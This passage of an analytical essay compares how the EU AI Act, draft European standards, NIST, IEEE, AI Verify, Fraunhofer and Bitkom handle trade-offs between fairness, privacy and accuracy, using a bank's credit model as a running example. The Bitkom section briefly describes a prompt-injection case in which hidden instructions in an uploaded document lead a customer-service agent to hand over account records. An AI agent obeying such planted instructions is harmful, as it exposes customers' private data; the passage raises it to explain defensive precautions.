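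The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that build or use other AI systems and models. The stated reason is that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, or in systems outside the high-risk class. The extension doesn't oblige these organisations to look for bias.

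The conditions are strict:

- Using the data must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The organisation must limit reuse of the data, protect it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, and control and document who sees it.
- Other parties may not receive or access the data.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
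- Its records must explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Here the law permits the fairness test but requires a minimum level of privacy protection, however much fairness would gain from less. This rule resolves the conflict between fairness and privacy without giving either a weight, and it is more useful to the bank than a general instruction to balance the two.

The deletion rule, however, makes repeated testing harder. Suppose the bank corrects its model, deletes the ethnicity data, and adds privacy noise a year later. It should then measure the gap between groups again, but it no longer has the ethnicity data. It could collect the data again, or argue that the correction isn't finished until the privacy work is. Because of the rule against access by others, an outside auditor who wants to know the leakage for each ethnic group would also probably have to rely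 on the bank's own calculations.

Protecting the test data can also affect the measurement. Replacing names with codes doesn't change the result, but suppose the bank also randomly switches the group label of one customer in ten. In the first example, the model wrongly refused 60 of 800 creditworthy people in group A and 90 of 600 in group B, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. After the switching, the expected figures are 63 of 780 (8.1%) and 87 of 620 (14.0%), a gap of about 6 points. A bank that allows a gap of up to 7 points would then pass a model that should fail, unless it corrected for the switching. It can make that correction because it knows how often labels were changed.

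### Late rules and unfinished standards

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet, so there are no enforcement cases to show how much "due consideration" of interactions a regulator will expect. The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

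Systems already in use before the relevant date generally do not have to meet the new requirements until someone significantly changes their design. Adding private training to an old loan model might count as such a change, so a bank could have a reason to leave a model that leaks data unchanged. Data protection law would still apply to the model.

A method for joint testing would naturally belong in a technical standard. When the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

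EN 18286 covers how an organisation runs its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European bodies that write the standards, describes requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body, links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which is separate from the requirements for the AI system itself. A good quality system should make staff more likely to rerun the fairness test after retraining, but a bank could follow every procedure and still have a model with a 9-point accuracy gap.

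The standard most relevant to Article 9 is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, defines risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It "requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable levels. Providers need criteria for individual remaining risks and for the overall remaining risk, and management is responsible for setting the policy behind them. Public consultation on the draft in Germany ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards body.

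Expressing every principle as a risk of harm gives the bank something like a common scale, so it can compare the likelihood of a leak with that of a wrongful refusal. But it still has to decide how severe each harm is, which brings back the problem of incommensurable values. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where this problem is hardest.

A separate draft standard, prEN 18283, covers bias. DIN's project page dates it to November 2026. The draft covers how to assess and treat bias in data, models and design choices, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. The company's own conception of fairness therefore helps determine what it tests for. That is reasonable, given how many conceptions there are, but it gives the bank considerable influence over a test meant to protect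 its applicants. Discrimination law still limits what the bank may choose.

Another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers logging, transparency and human oversight. So the standards are divided by subject, much as the Act's requirements are. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, also lists a planned technical report on how the standards supporting the Act fit together. That report should help companies navigate the documents, but it may not explain how private training affects a fairness correction.

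The people who write these standards will influence which measures of fairness or robustness companies use, so it matters who can follow their work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission was asked on 27 November to make the process more open.

### Voluntary schemes

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, contains the most explicit official warning against treating principles separately. It describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST warns that addressing them individually will not make a system trustworthy. In one example, which is almost exactly the bank's problem, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data is scarce, and so affect fairness.

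Yet the framework's list of things to measure covers the characteristics mostly one at a time, with separate items for safety, security, privacy and fairness. The framework says that analysis can reveal a trade-off but can't determine how to resolve it, which depends on the values involved and calls for a transparent, justified decision. Separating analysis from that decision is sound, but the framework lacks a procedure for measuring how large a trade-off is before deciding how to resolve it.

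The expert group that gave the European Commission its seven principles in 2019 advised developers to identify conflicting values, evaluate the risks of each possible trade-off, document the choice and keep reviewing it. It also said that whoever makes the choice should be accountable for how they made it. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the system should not go ahead in that form, a conclusion that a weighted sum can't produce.

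The engineering association IEEE has mostly worked one principle at a time, with separate standards for the transparency of autonomous systems (IEEE 7001), privacy in handling data (IEEE 7002) and algorithmic bias (IEEE 7003). The transparency standard sets out levels for different audiences, such as users and accident investigators, so a team can say precisely how transparent its system is to each. A company that applies all three standards can assess each principle well, but it still has to work out for itself whether explaining more to users has exposed somebody's data.

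Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit that the government open-sourced in 2023, covers eleven principles. Three of them, fairness, explainability and robustness, get technical tests that run on the model. All eleven get process checks, in which the company answers questions and supplies documents as evidence. Security, accountability and privacy-related matters such as data governance get only process checks. The toolkit doesn't set a pass mark.

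This design reflects what researchers can currently measure. It also helps with joint testing, though that may not have been its purpose, because the bank can run the three technical tests on the same version of its model and read the results in one report. But if private training widens the accuracy gap, the report will show only the gap, since none of the three tests measures the privacy gained in return.

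The assessment catalogue that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published in 2021 comes closest to a joint verdict. For each of six dimensions, including fairness, transparency and privacy, an assessor considers how much protection is needed, what the risks are and whether the measures against them are adequate. Finally, the assessor reviews the remaining risks across all the dimensions and the conflicts between them. At this step, the bank's assessor could ask whether the privacy guarantee justifies the weakness in fairness it caused. The answer would still depend on the assessor's judgement and on whether the bank had run the experiments that would reveal the conflict.

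Industry guidance has also begun to use the language of joint assessment. *Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, published in May 2026 by Bitkom, a German association of technology companies, treats security, safety, fairness and explainability as "interdependent control domains that must be addressed jointly". It focuses more on connections within a working system than on side effects of training. Suppose the bank gives a customer-service agent access to account records. An attacker might get the agent to hand over those records by hiding instructions in an uploaded document, turning a security weakness into a privacy breach. Separate scores for the language model wouldn't show how much damage this could do, because the damage depends on what the bank has connected the model to.

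Bitkom's guideline recommends giving such systems as little access as they need, monitoring them continuously and keeping people in charge of important decisions. These are useful precautions against failures that spread. The guideline gives security, fairness and explainability a chapter each but has no chapter on resolving conflicts between them.

| Scheme | Measuring | Improving | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
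| EU AI Act | Metrics and thresholds the provider sets in advance | Must consider how requirements interact | Each remaining risk, then the overall risk |
| NIST framework | Mostly one characteristic at a time | Warns about side effects | Left to the organisation, with reasons |
| EU expert group | Seven principles | Developers should look for conflicts | Documented trade-offs, or no release |
| IEEE standards | One standard per principle | Within each principle | Separately for each standard |
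| AI Verify | Technical tests for three principles, process checks for eleven | Left to the company | No pass mark |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Six dimensions | Measures for each dimension | Each dimension, then conflicts between them |
| Bitkom | By subject | Jointly, through shared controls | Through the company's own governance |

The schemes largely agree with the supporters of separate testing about measurement. They differ more about judging the results, and the strictest schemes keep separate requirements but add an overall review. The schemes are weakest on interactions. Neither Article 9 nor NIST's framework explains how to measure an interaction, although experimental designs for this have existed for decades. Official bodies have a fair reason not to prescribe a design, because these experiments are expensive to run on large models, but they could still require a company to rerun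 every relevant test on the version it releases.

### What development teams report

Written rules may have little to do with what developers do. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with researchers and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about how their work related to the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. The interviewees described tensions and trade-offs between the principles, so developers encounter these conflicts outside experiments designed to find them. Staff at a public research agency may have more time to think about such conflicts than staff at a company with a product to release.

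Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues later compared several ways of handling such trade-offs and found none that would suit every organisation. They proposed that teams look for tensions early, decide how much each principle matters, and justify and document what they choose. The board's disagreement about weights would come up when teams decide how much each principle matters. The final step, justifying and documenting the choice, resembles what the EU will require in technical documentation.

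*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on companies. It reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The review found that awareness of responsible AI has grown, companies have made the work more routine, and more teams use toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners often lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools are often poorly adapted to their product or industry.

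These problems would make joint testing difficult even for a willing team. A fairness specialist with no authority over the privacy team's schedule can't make that team wait for a new test. A general toolkit also won't account for the fact that the bank cares more about wrongful refusals than about overall accuracy. Deng and colleagues want researchers to design and evaluate responsible AI measures as part of a whole working organisation, rather than focus on isolated tools that check a model's outputs. They also want regulation to reward real accountability over completed procedures.

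Of the review's 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they describe practitioners' experiences but provide little evidence on whether a given practice makes products fairer or safer. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. None of the review's eight main themes is about conflicts between principles, so the review doesn't establish how often teams test principles together or who makes the final choice when the results conflict.

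The law will settle only part of the second question. Under the EU's rules the choice belongs to the provider, and the draft risk management standard makes the provider's management responsible for the policy behind that choice. The required signatures show who takes responsibility for each test report, but not whether the board saw both the 2-point model without a privacy guarantee and the 9-point model with one, or whether an engineer had already discarded one of them.
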